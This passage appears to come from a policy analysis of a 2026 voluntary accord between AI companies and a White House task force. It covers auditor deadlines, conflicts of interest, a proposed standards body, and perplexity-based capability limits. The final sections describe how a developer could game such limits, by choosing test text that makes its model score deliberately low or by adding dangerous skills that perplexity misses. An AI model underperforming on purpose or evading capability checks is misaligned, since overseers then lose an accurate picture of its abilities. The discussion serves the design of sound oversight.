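Trump said in September that a committee of about ten people would oversee the accord. By December the companies were dealing with a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. On 3 December the two sides agreed on dates for the accord's main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still describes the accord as "nonbinding".

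The dates in this table come from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The last column lists questions the commitments leave open.

| Deadline | Commitment | What is not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, and whether it can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor can see and when the audit must finish |
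| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Which controls it must include and how soon |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How strict the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance (an aim only) | Whether the meeting has to happen |

The dates improve on the September accord, which set no deadlines for a company to miss. Anyone can now ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. The companies accepted the dates about two months after signing, without a law requiring them to, which gives some support to those who called the accord a start.

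A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on 31 December and still not receive a report for years. If the board committee meets in January, it will probably have no finished audit to review, since the auditor may have started only a few weeks earlier. The committee could still examine the company's internal standards, but the company's own staff will have written those.

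Four weeks is also a short time to find an independent auditor for software this complex. Anthropic may be able to cite METR, SecureBio and Accenture, whose evaluators already work inside the company, although the accord does not define what counts as an audit. Companies without such arrangements may choose whichever auditor is available.

### Who chooses the auditor and who sees the results

The accord calls for each company to "partner with" an auditor, and the December commitments call for it to hire one. Both let the company choose the auditor, and the company presumably also pays. An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they can face legal consequences for a careless audit.

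The third layer's audit is also narrow, because the auditor assesses only whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". A filter designed to block 90 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons would meet that standard if it blocked 90 per cent, even if the remaining 10 per cent were far too many. Certifiers in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme similarly checked procedures rather than emissions, and researchers found no clear effect on pollution or accidents.

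Tom Wheeler makes a broader version of this criticism in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution. He argues that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, is more positive in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a good step, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered. The two views are compatible, because companies may well know better than officials which controls suit their models, but a standard prevents each company from deciding alone how good those controls have to be.

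The auditor's findings go to the board committee. Neither the accord nor the December commitments require a company to publish its audit or send it to the task force, and the company has to announce only the roadmap. Zuckerberg said the aim was to give customers and the American people confidence that the technology works as intended, but under these terms the public would mostly have to rely on what the company says.

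A company could keep the details of its security secret and still publish the auditor's name, what the auditor was allowed to examine, and the overall conclusion. This would raise q, the chance that someone notices a breach.

### Hassabis's standards body

A joint body could choose the auditors or do the testing itself. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release.

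FINRA is a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. If AI had an equivalent, a developer could not choose a lenient auditor, and every developer would take the same tests. Staff who tested models from several companies would also learn what good safeguards look like much faster than an auditor who saw only one company's.

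A voluntary AI standards body would lack FINRA's power over its members. FINRA has that power because the law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a federal regulator supervises its work. A broker that FINRA expels can lose its business, while an AI developer that left a voluntary body would lose some goodwill but keep selling its models.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find flaws but can't change a company's behaviour on their own. She wants agreed ways to measure safety, a channel for telling the right outsiders when a model fails, an obligation to fix the problem, and clarity about who is responsible for what. She warns that without these, testing could become "a checkbox exercise". The accord makes a board committee responsible for seeing that problems are fixed, which covers part of her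 list, but it has no agreed measures of safety and no channel for reporting failures to anyone outside the company.

Competition law is another obstacle, and Amodei has asked the government to waive its restrictions for safety work. Martin suggests that Trump's signature on a document in which the companies promise to meet and set standards could be read as a sign that federal enforcers would not interfere. The signature would not bind a later administration, so it is a weak basis for a permanent body.

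### Limits on capability and the dispute over perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Unlike the accord, this plan could require a company to hold a model back. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

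A limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A tester shows the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability it had given to each word that actually came next. (Strictly, models work with tokens, which can be parts of words.) For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

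If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if choosing between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would bar developers from going below a set perplexity without showing their safeguards.

Perplexity is appealing because it gives a single number and doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model has become "dangerous". Anthropic's thresholds for AI research and OpenAI's for long-range autonomy both depend on such judgements, which the companies make about their own models.

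Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

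Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into a network without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Two models could both have a perplexity of 4 while only one could carry out a serious cyberattack. A developer that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore stay within it while making its model more dangerous.

A developer that could choose the test passage could also make its model look weak by picking text unlike the model's training data, since a model usually predicts the kind of writing it was trained on better than other kinds. Companies normally want high scores on AI tests, so testers are used to watching for exaggeration, but under a capability limit they would have to watch for deliberately low scores.

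A developer can't be the only one to measure its own compliance. If rivals and governments can't tell whether a company has exceeded the limit, q is close to zero, and even a harsh penalty would have little effect. Even a developer that wants to keep the agreement has a strong reason to exceed the limit if it suspects a rival of secretly doing so, and neither company can prove its compliance with a number it calculated itself.

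An outside tester would at least have to choose the text, keep it secret and run the test on the models the company actually uses, including unreleased ones. Kaplan's objection suggests that the tester would also need to measure practical skills such as hacking and AI research, because a single text-prediction score leaves too much out. Using more tests makes the results harder to game, but someone then has to decide how much each skill counts, which brings back some of the judgement that perplexity was meant to avoid. A standards body like the one Hassabis proposed could make those decisions for everyone, whereas the auditors that the six companies have promised to hire by 31 December will each work for one company.
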